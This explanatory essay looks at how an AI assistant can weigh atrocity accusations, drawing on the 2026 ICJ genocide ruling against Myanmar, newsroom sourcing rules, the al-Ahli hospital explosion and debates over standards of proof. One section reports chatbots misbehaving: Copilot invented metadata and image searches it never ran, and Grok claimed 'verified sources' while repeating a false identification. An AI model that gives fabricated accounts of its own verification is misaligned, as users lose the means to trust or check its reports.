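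Investigators looked for genocidal intent in the army's conduct and its context. They considered discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations against the Rohingya, and how forces selected villages and victims. They also considered the scale and systematic character of the violence, and how the authorities razed Rohingya villages and resettled other communities on the land.

The judges then asked whether anything else could explain the pattern. They accepted that ARSA had attacked police and army posts, but found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". According to Milanovic, soldiers carried out the vast majority of the killings on people already in their power. That made it hard for Myanmar to argue that civilians had died in attacks on military targets. The judges were "fully convinced" that Myanmar's forces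 intended to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya population.

The Court did not accept all of The Gambia's claims. By 14 votes to one, the judges rejected the charge that Myanmar was responsible for direct and public incitement of private individuals to genocide. They also saw no conclusive proof that Myanmar had imposed measures intended to prevent births, one of the four kinds of genocidal act The Gambia had alleged. An assistant that knows only the headline could easily and wrongly say that the Court found against Myanmar on both points, especially since Myanmar did restrict Rohingya marriages and births.

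### The six dissenters

Vice-President Sebutinde and Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue, Nolte and Kress wrote a joint dissent. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, they did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they thought the evidence did not prove genocidal intent, because it could also reasonably be explained by an intent to displace the Rohingya by force or to punish them collectively for ARSA's attacks.

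The dissent therefore gives little support to the claim that the atrocities did not happen. Forced displacement can be a crime against humanity, and the laws of war forbid collective punishment. Someone who cites the six judges as evidence that the army was merely fighting terrorists has misread the dissent.

More evidence of the same kind might not have changed the dissenters' minds. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar: The Bottom Line* (2026), Milanovic explains that, for them, the evidence would fall short even if every fact in it were proven. As a hypothetical example, suppose a judge starts out thinking that an intent to destroy the group and an intent only to expel it are equally likely. Burned villages fit both explanations about equally well, so they leave the odds at one to one. Shooting people who are already fleeing might be three times as likely if the army intends to destroy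 the group, which would raise the probability of that intent to 75%. A second, independent finding of equal strength would raise it to 90%, roughly where judges put the criminal standard. But judges who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether the two findings are independent. If they are not, because soldiers bent on collective punishment would have done both, the probability stays below 90%.

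The dissenters also accused the majority of interpreting "destruction" more loosely than before and of being much more flexible about evidence. By Milanovic's account, they thought the majority had kept the strict test in name while relying on factors that blur the distinction between genocide and both ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, make a similar criticism and add that blurring this distinction won't necessarily strengthen the Genocide Convention's protections.

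Milanovic thinks this is partly accurate as a description. In the first part of his longer EJIL: Talk! post, he writes that the Court kept its high standard of proof but assessed the evidence more flexibly than it used to. He still considers the majority's approach legitimate on the whole, though he does not say that he would have decided the case the same way. He also points out that in Bosnia's and Croatia's cases against Serbia, the Court could build on the judgments of a criminal tribunal. For Myanmar, it relied mainly on UN fact-finders and investigators. If the judges had insisted on earlier convictions, a state could have protected itself by prosecuting nobody and keeping foreign investigators out. That is a good reason to accept other kinds of evidence, but it does not show that the evidence in this case ruled out the dissenters' explanations.

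The majority has a stronger reply on what counts as an alternative explanation. Genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but it does not have to be the army's only intent. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, writes that the judges agreed on this but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. A commander may want a group's land and decide to destroy the group to get it. Evidence that he wanted the land does not help his defence unless it suggests that he would have been content with expulsion. Klamberg argues that courts need a method for testing whether the evidence supports an alternative and whether that alternative excludes an intent to destroy. An assistant can apply the same two tests to any rival explanation a user offers.

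### What an assistant could have said at each date

| Date | In the assistant's own voice | Attributed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | "More than half a million Rohingya have fled to Bangladesh since August. Many of their villages have burned, and soldiers very probably killed large numbers of civilians." | "The UN's human rights chief calls this ethnic cleansing. Myanmar says it is responding to insurgent attacks." |
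| December 2018 | "Myanmar's forces killed thousands of Rohingya civilians in 2017 and drove more than 700,000 people out." | "A UN mission says senior generals should be prosecuted for genocide. Myanmar denies genocide, and no court has ruled." |
| February 2020 | "The International Court of Justice has ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya. It has not decided whether genocide took place." | "The Gambia accuses Myanmar of genocide. Aung San Suu Kyi says there may have been war crimes but that refugees exaggerated." |
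| April 2022 | "The killings and expulsions were almost certainly crimes against humanity." | "The US government has concluded that they were also genocide. The case in The Hague continues." |
| February 2026 | "The hearings are over and the judges are deliberating." | "The Gambia says an intent to destroy is the only reasonable conclusion. Myanmar says it was a legitimate counter-terrorist operation." |
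| December 2026 | "Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017, as the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six." | "Six judges accepted that there were serious violations but thought forced displacement or collective punishment could explain them. Myanmar calls the ruling unfair." |

Within months, it was close to certain that the killings and the displacement had happened. By the end of 2018, investigators had a minimum estimate of the deaths and strong evidence of who was responsible. The Court's figure of at least 10,000 dead is in line with the mission's estimate from eight years earlier, so an assistant should not cite the two as independent counts. The questions of intent and genocide were not settled until the Court ruled in November 2026. An assistant that withheld judgment on everything until then would have spent about eight years expressing doubt about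 killings that were already well established.

The December 2026 sentence is the most debatable one in the table. An assistant can state the genocide as fact because the Court applied its most demanding standard, heard Myanmar's defence and gave a final judgment. The sentence should include the vote because the judges split on intent, which is what makes the killings genocide. If a user asks what the generals wanted as a question of history, not law, the assistant should be less sure about their intent than about the killings. AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports that Myanmar's government called the ruling a "great disappointment". The assistant should include that reaction when describing Myanmar's position, but it adds no evidence about what happened in 2017.

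### What an older model would get wrong

A model whose training ended in mid-2026 would probably describe the killings and displacement correctly, but it would omit the ruling and present the case as undecided. It might add that the Court had never held a state responsible for committing genocide. That was true in May 2026, when Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) described Srebrenica as the Court's only clear finding that genocide occurred. In that case, the Court held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent and punish the genocide.

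The model might also wrongly correct a user who has the facts right. If someone writes that the International Court of Justice found Myanmar guilty of genocide, an assistant relying on memory may reply that the case is still pending. It would do better to search first. If it cannot search, it should say when its information ends and that the court may have ruled since then. It can point out that "guilty" is a term for criminal trials, but it should not deny the ruling because of that.

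Search results can also go out of date within hours. AFP's *Myanmar forces killed 'thousands of Rohingya', says top UN court* (2026), last updated at 10:45 GMT on 19 November, described the Court as still weighing whether the army's actions amounted to genocide. Less than two hours later, Milanovic published a post giving the nine-to-six result. Both pages bear the date of the judgment, so an assistant that compared only their dates could not tell which was current.

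## How newsrooms confirm and word reports of atrocities

In the first days after a massacre, no court has ruled and the United Nations has not published a report, so an AI assistant that searches the web will find mostly news. News organisations have rules for what they may state as fact, what they must attribute and what they should hold back until they know more. An assistant can use many of these rules itself, and it needs to know them to read the news correctly, because a phrase such as "could not independently verify" is weaker evidence about whether an accusation is true than it seems.

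### Sources, replies and corrections

Suppose a reporter hears that soldiers have shot civilians in a town. Under *Standards & Values*, the handbook of the news agency Reuters, the best source is generally a Reuters journalist or camera at the scene. If Reuters had nobody there, two or more sources are better than one, and the reporter should weigh each unnamed source's track record, position and motive. Reuters will run a story based on one anonymous source only in exceptional cases, with special authorisation. Its journalists may never write "sources" when they have only one.

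The Associated Press's *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) has similar rules for anonymous sources. The source must be reliable and in a position to know, the information must be vital and available no other way, and a manager must know who the source is. The agency usually seeks more than one such source and may hold a story while reporters look for another. Before repeating another outlet's anonymous material, its reporters must try to confirm it or get it on the record. If they use it anyway, they must name the outlet, which lets readers trace the claim.

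The Associated Press's advice on anonymous sources requires its journalists to attribute any disputable fact that they did not witness, gather or confirm themselves. United Nations missions similarly distinguish between primary and secondary sources. Ali and colleagues list investigators' own observations, confidential interviews with witnesses and a government's public admissions as possible primary sources, while material from non-governmental organisations usually counts as secondary. Unlike a mission, a newspaper can publish an accusation based only on secondary sources if it names who made it, so an accusation in a respected newspaper may not have met any standard of proof.

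Reporters give the army a chance to reply. The Associated Press requires them to make significant efforts to reach anyone they portray negatively, to allow a reasonable time for a response, and to explain those efforts if they fail. The reply can also be evidence. If the army says its troops were in the town but fired only at gunmen, it has conceded that they were there. The reply doesn't have to get equal space. Reuters tells its journalists that the perpetrator of an atrocity may warrant less space than the victims, which gives some protection against the press habit of false balance.

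When the Associated Press gets a fact wrong, its rules require it to label the fix a correction and forbid softer words such as "clarifies".

The BBC's editorial guidelines put accuracy ahead of speed, which can mean holding a story back, as a much less serious case shows. In August 2023 a post on the Instagram account of Lil Tay, a teenage internet celebrity, announced that she had died. News organisations reported the death and cited the post, but a day later she turned out to be alive. The Reuters Institute's *How the BBC fact-checks celebrity deaths (and other prominent news stories)* interviews a BBC journalist whose newsroom had waited. The other organisations had attributed the claim correctly, but their readers still came to believe that she had died.

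### What the usual phrases mean

Newsrooms have no common scale of confidence, and none of these phrases corresponds exactly to a legal standard. The comparison below is approximate.

| Wording | What the newsroom usually has | Nearest legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Stated as fact, or "confirmed" | A reporter at the scene, or several independent sources and checked images | At least the balance of probabilities, and sometimes close to beyond reasonable doubt for an event that reporters saw |
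| "Believed to be genuine" | Footage that passed several checks, none of them conclusive | Balance of probabilities or better, but only for the footage |
| "According to survivors" | People who made the claim | None: the newsroom vouches only that they said it |
| "Could not independently verify" | A claim that its reporters had no way to check, or no time to | None |

The BBC has used the second kind of wording on air. According to iMediaEthics, a site that covers journalism ethics, the BBC tells viewers that it could not fully authenticate a piece of footage but believes it is genuine after additional checks. This is more useful than "unverified" alone because viewers learn what the checks suggested.

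The phrase "could not independently verify" describes a newsroom's access to the evidence. If the army has closed the road to the town, every outlet will use the phrase, whether the accusation is true or false. An assistant that finds it in twenty articles should not count it as twenty separate reasons for doubt, because the same road closure explains all of them.

"According to" has a different weakness, because it can introduce either a forensic team that spent a month at the graves or a ministry press officer who has never been to the town. Reuters asks its journalists to give as much detail about sources as they can and to be explicit about what they don't know. An assistant that shortens "according to two nurses who treated the wounded" to "according to reports" removes the detail a reader needs to judge the claim.

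### How to check a video

The Associated Press requires that online video of killings be accurate and unmanipulated, and that it show what its caption claims. The caption is often the problem, because genuine video of one war can be presented as footage of another.

The main written standard for this work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) produced with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It covers how to find, preserve and verify online material so that courts and inquiries can use it. *Citizen Media Research and Verification*, a framework for human rights researchers, has a similar sequence: saving a copy of the video, reviewing its metadata (the file's record of when and how it was made), establishing where it came from, and then analysing what it shows.

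To trace a video's origin, investigators look for the earliest copy and the person who filmed it, who may not be the person who posted it. The golden rule of the BBC team that checked material from the public was to get whoever posted it on the phone, according to Nieman Lab's *From Nieman Reports* (2012). The journalist can then ask for the original file and what was just outside the frame. A reverse image search, which finds matching pictures online, may also turn up an older copy. If that copy predates the alleged massacre, the video can't show it. Failing to find one proves little, because the video may be new or the search may have missed an older copy.

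Investigators establish where a video was filmed by comparing the ridge line, a minaret or the street layout with satellite images. They can narrow down when it was filmed from shadows, the weather or a building that shelling destroyed on a known date. To corroborate the video, they look for evidence that doesn't depend on the same person, such as a second video from another angle or a hospital record that matches a visible wound.

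Some details remain ambiguous. Nieman Reports describes a video that reached the BBC team in which Arabic-speaking soldiers seem to bury a man alive. Several of them wear sneakers, which could point to actors or to a badly equipped army.

Even a genuine video proves only part of an accusation. If a man in the video says that a colonel ordered the shooting, OHCHR requires investigators to authenticate the video and verify his statement separately. The protocol distinguishes evidence of the crime itself from "linkage evidence", which connects the crime to someone higher up who did not personally commit it. A video of soldiers shooting prisoners may prove that the shooting happened without establishing the colonel's responsibility. An assistant that has confirmed the video should not treat everything people say about it as confirmed.

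### Three reports or one report three times

A short calculation shows how much copied reports can mislead. Suppose that before reading any reports, an assistant thinks a massacre is as likely to have happened as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. It then finds a report of a kind that is four times as likely to appear if the massacre happened as if it didn't. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

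If three reporters each found their own witnesses, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is about 98%. If all three reports repeat one activist's post, the odds stay at 4 to 1, because the second and third reports would have appeared whether or not the post was true. This difference matters even more when the accusation was unlikely to begin with.

| Starting odds | Three independent reports | Three reports copied from one source |
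|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (50%) | 64 to 1 (98%) | 4 to 1 (80%) |
| 1 to 9 (10%) | 64 to 9 (88%) | 4 to 9 (31%) |

In the second row, a mistake about copying turns "probably not" into "very probably".

News reports of an atrocity are often only partly independent of one another. If one newspaper's interview with a survivor multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4, even odds become 4 to 1. If a second newspaper then phones the same survivor and finds her account consistent, that might multiply the odds by another 1.5, to 6 to 1. Witnesses can also influence one another, particularly if they have spent weeks in the same refugee camp. The factor of 4 is an illustration, and nobody can measure it precisely for a real news report.

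Reports that copy one another share details such as an odd round number, a misspelt name or a photograph, or they credit the same agency. Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, reported that the chatbot Grok had misidentified old footage of Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. Samaa TV credited an investigation by the news agency AFP, so a reader who finds both reports still has only one source.

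### The al-Ahli hospital explosion

On 17 October 2023, ten days into the war between Israel and Hamas, an explosion killed many people at al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City, where displaced families were sheltering in the grounds. Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry blamed an Israeli air strike and soon put the death toll at about 500. The New York Times led its website with the headline "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinians Say". A BBC correspondent said on air that, given the size of the explosion, it was hard to see what else it could be but an Israeli strike. The BBC later said he had been wrong to speculate.

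Israel denied responsibility and blamed a misfired rocket from Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group allied with Hamas. Islamic Jihad denied this. Protests broke out across the region that night, and Jordan cancelled a summit with President Biden.

Daylight pictures showed burned cars and a small crater in the car park, with the hospital buildings still standing. This damage did not fit well with the large bombs Israeli aircraft usually drop. American intelligence agencies concluded that Israel was not responsible and estimated that probably between 100 and 300 people had died, while the ministry's final count was 471. The Associated Press, CNN and the Wall Street Journal each examined footage and judged a rocket from inside Gaza the most likely cause. Human Rights Watch reached a similar view in November but had no fragments of the munition to examine and called for a full investigation.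 Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, disputed Israel's account.

The later analyses were not fully independent either, because several relied partly on the same Al Jazeera clip of a projectile breaking up in the night sky. The New York Times then found that this projectile had apparently come from Israel and had exploded miles from the hospital. Because the clip showed a different event, it did not establish that Israel hit the hospital, and it no longer supported the misfired-rocket account. The Associated Press dropped the clip from its analysis but kept its conclusion because of other evidence.

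On 23 October the New York Times published an editors' note admitting that its early coverage "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and had not made clear that the claims could not yet be verified. The headline had attributed its claim, as the rules require, but a single "Palestinians Say" at the end covered the explosion, the number of dead and the identity of the attacker, when only the explosion was well established. The size of the headline also suggested a confidence that the attribution could not offset. "Explosion at Gaza hospital, many feared dead, cause unclear" would have been accurate that evening, and later findings would not have required a correction.

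The evidence now makes a misfired Palestinian rocket more likely than an Israeli strike, but not certain. An assistant can say this in its own voice. It should also report both sides' denials and shouldn't present the early headline as proof that newspapers invented the deaths.

### How assistants handle fresh events

In August 2025, X users asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, about a photograph of an emaciated girl in her mother's arms. An AFP photographer had taken it in Gaza City that month, but Grok identified the girl as a Yemeni child photographed in 2018. AFP reported that Grok, when challenged, replied that it relied on verified sources, then acknowledged the error, then gave the Yemen answer again the next day. A French member of parliament who had posted the picture faced accusations of spreading disinformation. Grok's false answer was a literal denial, in Cohen's sense, of something a named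 photographer had seen.

A test published the same month suggests how such mistakes happen. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten published press photographs and asked whether each was real, who took it, and where and when it was taken (*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). Of 280 answers, 14 (5%) correctly gave the place, date and photographer. The chatbots mostly described the picture in words and searched for those words instead of matching the image itself. One model mistook a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for one wrecked by shelling in Ukraine, because "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both.

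GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, labeled a genuine Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza as AI-generated. Its stated reason was that a thorough search had not found the picture in reputable outlets, but a failed search does not prove that a photograph is fake. Microsoft's Copilot invented its checks, citing nonexistent metadata and several image searches, then placed a photograph of the Myanmar earthquake in Moscow. A false account of verification does more damage than a wrong guess because it gives the user a reason to stop checking.

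The models have changed since then, and GPT-5 already did better than its predecessor, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published more recent results in August 2026. From February, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about circulating claims just before publishing their own fact checks, and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, 33 before publication and six after. The charity does not say how many answers were right, so the error rate is unknown.

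Several of the errors concerned the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real. ChatGPT mistook a scene from an Egyptian television series for footage of an Israeli soldier. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake when it said genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and it repeated the claim after Full Fact had published the correct answer. An assistant that correctly identifies the funeral picture as fake can still mislead readers if it doesn't say that children may still have died.

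OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface, not the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims. These are fair objections to using the results as a measure of what most people see, but they don't explain why models often corrected their answers once a fact check was online, sometimes citing it. Those corrections depended on people having already checked the claims.

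That may also explain why another test went much better. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. In one story, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. NPR reported in its headline that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". NewsGuard already had fact-check documents for these stories, while Full Fact deliberately asked its questions before its own article existed. An assistant that accurately repeats existing fact-checks may still be poor at verifying new claims itself.

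AI assistants have trouble with attribution even when the facts are old. A 2025 study by European public broadcasters, including the BBC, found serious sourcing problems in 31% of assistants' answers about the news, such as claims that the cited source did not support (Al Jazeera, *AI models misrepresent news events nearly half the time, study says*, 2025). Tech Brew (2025) reports that the assistants had particular trouble with fast-moving stories. Misattribution removes the main safeguard for an atrocity claim, since "according to the UN" is worse than no attribution if the UN never said it.

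### What an assistant can borrow

An assistant can follow many of the newsroom rules within a conversation. It can name the original source, look for the accused party's published reply, and check whether ten articles all rely on one report. It can read Arabic, Burmese and Hebrew reports together faster than most newsrooms could. It may also spot useful clues in an image. Tow Center researchers found that most of the models could read blurred signs in the background of a protest photograph, which helped them find the exact location. An assistant should present such clues as leads to check, and it should never describe a search that it did not run.

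An AI assistant can't phone the person who posted a video, visit the hospital or judge how a witness reacts to a difficult question. It also can't easily follow the Reuters principle that it is better to be late than wrong, because the user wants an answer now. When the Associated Press corrects a story, it notifies the outlets that carried it, but an assistant usually has no way to reach someone it misinformed yesterday. It therefore has more reason than a newspaper to state the uncertainty in its first answer.

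The assistant should call part of a claim "not yet established" when the only accounts of it come from the parties involved or from a single unchecked source, and the evidence that would settle it is still missing. It should say which part it means and what is missing. On the night of 17 October 2023, it could have said: "An explosion at al-Ahli hospital has killed many people. Gaza's health ministry blames an Israeli air strike, and Israel's military says it is investigating. No independent source has yet established the cause or the number of dead."

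The same words would have been a poor answer by the end of November. Investigators had by then studied the crater and the videos, and most who published an analysis favoured one explanation. An assistant that still said only "not yet established" would have withheld their findings. An assistant that uses the phrase should search again if the user returns to the question.

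## Whether a graver accusation needs stronger proof

Before an AI assistant stops calling an accusation "not yet established" and states it as fact, it has to decide how much evidence is enough. Many people feel that graver accusations need stronger proof, so that calling something genocide takes more evidence than calling it looting. The International Court of Justice agrees. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this idea for English child-protection cases in 2008. In 2026, one of the nine International Court judges who ruled against Myanmar invited her colleagues to reconsider the court's position.

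### The dispute among judges

The Court's rule goes back to its first case, decided in 1949. British warships had hit mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and Britain argued that Yugoslavia had laid them with Albania's connivance. As Farnelli (2022) recounts in *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof*, a witness described similar mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships, but Britain could not show that those ships had laid this minefield. The judges required more certainty for a charge of such "exceptional gravity". They did hold Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, because nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge.

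In its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for such grave charges (paragraph 209). It reaffirmed this in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026, paragraph 80), along with the principle that the certainty needed depends on how serious the allegation is.

There is a good case for the rule. A finding of genocide stays with a country for generations, and no one can appeal the Court's judgments. A country's enemies also gain more from a grave accusation, so they have more reason to invent one. The lawyer Patrick Kinsch notes in *On the Uncertainties Surrounding the Standard of Proof* (2009) that a court that lowers its standard will compensate more victims, but also some people who were never victims. He adds that the court's condemnation carries less moral force if the judges doubt that the abuse took place.

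Opponents of a higher standard can also appeal to the gravity of the accusation. The European Court of Human Rights requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that a state tortured someone. One of its judges, Giovanni Bonello, objected that such cases call for the highest level of protection, not the highest level of proof. Kinsch cites other lawyers who would lower the standard because the violations are so serious. If proof must rise with gravity, a government gets more benefit of the doubt as the allegation against it gets worse, even though it may control the prisons, the archives and access to the graves.

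Judge Hilary Charlesworth took up the question in the Myanmar case. At the January 2026 hearings, her questions and Judge Hmoud's helped make the difference between a person's criminal guilt and a state's responsibility a recurring issue, according to Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal “Intent to Destroy”* (2026). The difference matters because a state, unlike a convicted person, cannot go to prison. In her separate opinion, she invited the Court to depart from its established position, but the majority declined. She treats "fully conclusive" evidence as a requirement for genocide alone, while Marko Milanovic, writing on EJIL: Talk!, thinks the Court would also demand it for war crimes and crimes against humanity. If he is right, a state that accuses another of a lesser crime before this Court has fewer things to prove but must prove them just as firmly.

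The Court has not always followed its own rule. In a 2003 case the United States said it had attacked Iranian oil platforms in self-defence, so it had to show that Iran had attacked first. That was also a grave charge, but for one of the alleged attacks the judges looked only at the balance of the evidence. Two years later, when Congo and Uganda accused each other of using force, Judge Kateka complained in dissent that his colleagues had not applied the stricter standard. Farnelli finds that these cases leave it unclear which charges count as exceptionally grave.

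The English case, *In re B (Children)* (2008), concerned children whom a local authority wanted to take into care. The trial judge could not decide whether their father had sexually abused their older half-sister. Maclean and Hall explain in *The standard of proof in children cases* that since a 1996 ruling, people working in child protection had generally accepted that serious allegations needed an enhanced standard of proof. The Lords unanimously rejected this. Baroness Hale wrote that the standard was "the simple balance of probabilities, neither more nor less", however serious the allegation or its consequences. LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure* records that in 2009 the new Supreme Court applied the same standard to deciding which of several people had harmed a child.

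The ruling binds only English courts and concerned families, not states. But its reasoning separates two ideas that people often confuse: that a grave act is less likely to have happened, and that a mistake about it does more harm.

### When grave acts are not rare

An event that almost never happens takes strong evidence to prove, whether it is harmless or a crime. Baroness Hale saw "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability". She gave the example of an animal seen in Regent's Park, in London. It is probably a dog if it is on grass where people walk their dogs, but it may well be a lion if it is next to the lions' enclosure at the zoo and the door is open.

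A massacre of civilians in a peaceful country is extremely unlikely in any given town and week. Suppose the odds are 1 to 100,000. Two independent reports that each multiply the odds by 4 raise them only to about 1 to 6,250. Now suppose an army has entered 44 towns in a month and killed civilians in 11 of them. For the next town, the odds before any report arrives are about 1 to 3, and the same two reports raise them to 16 to 3, a probability of 84%.

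War also produces more fabricated atrocity reports, so each report may be weaker evidence. If propaganda reduces the factor from 4 to 2, the probability in the second case falls to 57%. An assistant should make that adjustment because the sources are less reliable, not because the alleged crime is graver.

Genocidal intent is much rarer than massacre, even in war, so an assistant can reasonably start with a lower probability for the intent than for the killing. But it should not estimate that probability from the Court's record. Opinio Juris published the criticism that the Court's standards are "structurally designed" to make genocide findings rare. If that is even partly true, the small number of findings is weak evidence of how often states commit genocide.

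### A threshold for stating a claim as fact

The other idea concerns costs. Suppose that an assistant must either state an accusation as fact or cast doubt on it. Call the harm of stating a false accusation A, the harm of doubting a true one D, and the probability that the accusation is true p. Stating it does harm only if it is false, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × A. Doubting it does harm only if it is true, so the expected harm is p × D. Stating it is the better choice when

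(1 − p) × A < p × D, which is the same as p > A / (A + D).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Kinsch explains that the civil standard is usually justified on the same grounds, that an error in the claimant's favour is generally no worse than one in the respondent's. If a false accusation does nine times as much harm as the other mistake, A = 9D and the threshold is 0.9. Blackstone's ratio of ten guilty people to one innocent corresponds to A = 10D in the same formula.

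The threshold depends only on the ratio of A, the harm of believing a false charge, to D, the harm of doubting a true one. Believing a false charge of genocide may do ten times as much harm as believing a false charge of looting, but if doubting a true charge of genocide also does ten times as much harm as doubting a true charge of looting, the threshold doesn't change. Baroness Hale made a similar point about children, who may lose their family if a court wrongly believes an allegation and stay with an abuser if it wrongly rejects one. To justify a higher threshold for graver accusations, the Court's defenders have to show that gravity increases A by a larger factor than D.

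A graver accusation sometimes does need stronger proof. Suppose a user asks an assistant to name the corporal who fired on the crowd. A false answer could get an innocent man killed, while omitting the name does the victims comparatively little harm if the assistant still says that soldiers killed them. It seems reasonable to treat the false answer as at least nine times as bad as the omission. For the claim that "soldiers killed civilians in this town", wrongly asserting it and wrongly leaving it out may be close to equally bad. Both statements concern the same crime, so the difference comes from who would suffer from each mistake.

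If both kinds of error were equally harmful, an assistant following the formula would state as fact a claim that is 51% likely to be true, which is absurd. The problem is that the formula assumes a forced choice between true and false, which courts have to make but assistants don't. Lord Hoffmann wrote in *In re B* that the law uses only the values 0 and 1, so a judge in doubt must treat the event as not having happened.

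Adding "probably" as a third option changes the calculation. A graded answer does some small harm, because some readers will miss the "probably" and others will find it evasive. Suppose A and D are both 10 and this harm is 1. Flat assertion then beats the graded answer only when (1 − p) × 10 is less than 1, which means p is above 0.9. Flat doubt is best only when p is below 0.1. Between those values, the assistant should say how likely the accusation is. The original formula still sets a minimum, since an assistant should never flatly assert an accusation whose probability is below A/(A + D), but if a massacre is 70% likely, the answer should convey about 70%.

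Nobody can measure A and D for a real accusation. The formula is useful mainly because it makes people say which mistake they fear more, and by how much.

### Whether an informant should weigh the costs

Philosophers of science have argued about the same problem since the 1950s under the name "inductive risk", the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid moral judgments, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain and they have to decide how much evidence is enough. He thought the amount should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, scientists need more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

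Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. A doctor treating children and a vet treating animals might use the same finding about a vaccine but want different levels of certainty, so the scientist cannot pick one threshold that suits both. An assistant is in much the same position. An editor deciding whether to print an accusation, a lawyer preparing an asylum claim and a student writing an essay may all ask it about the same massacre. A mistake would have different consequences for each of them, and the assistant often doesn't know who is asking.

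Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% must first accept that 70% is the right figure, which is another judgment about when the evidence is good enough. Heather Douglas extended the point in 2000 to the choices scientists make before they have a figure. In one of her examples, three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and reached different tumour counts. Atrocity investigators face similar borderline judgments when they decide whether a dead man without a uniform was a civilian, and an assistant faces them when it decides whether two witnesses are independent or when to stop searching.

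Jeffrey has the better advice for most answers, but Douglas is right that following it won't remove every judgment about the consequences of error. She later argued that these consequences may affect how much evidence someone requires but must never serve as evidence themselves. An assistant can therefore search longer before naming the corporal, but the danger of naming him is no reason to lower its estimate of the probability that he fired.

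Martin (2026) reports in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that shortly before the Myanmar judgment, the American ambassador to the United Nations, Mike Waltz, warned the Court against lowering the threshold for proving genocide. Waltz argued that others could later use a weaker standard against the United States and its allies. Critics of the existing standard say that it makes genocide nearly impossible to prove. Both arguments concern what a court should require, and neither changes the probability that Myanmar's soldiers intended to destroy the Rohingya.

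### The Bryce Report and later disbelief

One of the two mistakes can lead to the other, though the formula treats them as separate. In May 1915 a British government committee under Viscount Bryce, a former ambassador to Washington, published a report on German atrocities in Belgium. It drew on about 1,200 statements, mostly from Belgian refugees. The committee did not question the witnesses itself, the statements were not under oath, and the report withheld most names. It printed accounts of mass shootings but also lurid stories, including one of a soldier who sang as he carried off a small child on his bayonet.

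The mass shootings were real. John Horne and Alan Kramer found in 2001 that German troops had killed about 6,500 Belgian and French civilians in 1914, more than 600 of them in Dinant. But many of the lurid stories lacked good evidence. When people learned between the wars how the committee had worked, many dismissed the whole report, including the killings in Dinant as well as the story of the child on the bayonet.

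In August 1943, a draft British and American declaration on German crimes in Poland mentioned gas chambers. Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, advised against publicly giving credence to the reports of gassing. They reminded him of a false story from 1917 that Germans were boiling down corpses for fat, which he said had led people to dismiss true reports as propaganda. The Allies removed the reference, although German camps had by then been gassing people for well over a year.

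Cavendish-Bentinck accepted in the same note that the Germans were out to destroy Jews who were unfit for work. He wrongly doubted the method, partly because of an earlier lie. The Bryce Report was only one source of such doubt, and antisemitism and the unprecedented scale of the killing also made people slow to believe. But a false accusation clearly makes people refuse to believe some true ones later, and that harm belongs in A.

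The committee could have confidently reported the shootings at Dinant before it could prove every claim about Belgium. It could have left out the bayonet story or said that it rested on unchecked statements. An assistant answering a question about Belgium in 1914 can do the same by stating flatly that German troops killed thousands of civilians and saying that the story of the child remains unsubstantiated.

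## How much weight a government's word deserves

Viscount Bryce's report on Belgium had the backing of the British government, which was at war with Germany, the country the report accused. Governments often know more about an atrocity than anyone except the killers and the survivors, but they can also have the strongest motives to lie about it. How much an AI assistant should rely on a government depends on what the government has supplied.

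| What a government supplies | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, such as satellite images or intercepted calls | Whatever the material shows once outsiders can check it | Whether the government held back material that points the other way |
| A denial | The government's official position | Almost everything else |
| An admission against interest | Usually the facts it concedes | Facts the concession may protect, such as who gave the orders |
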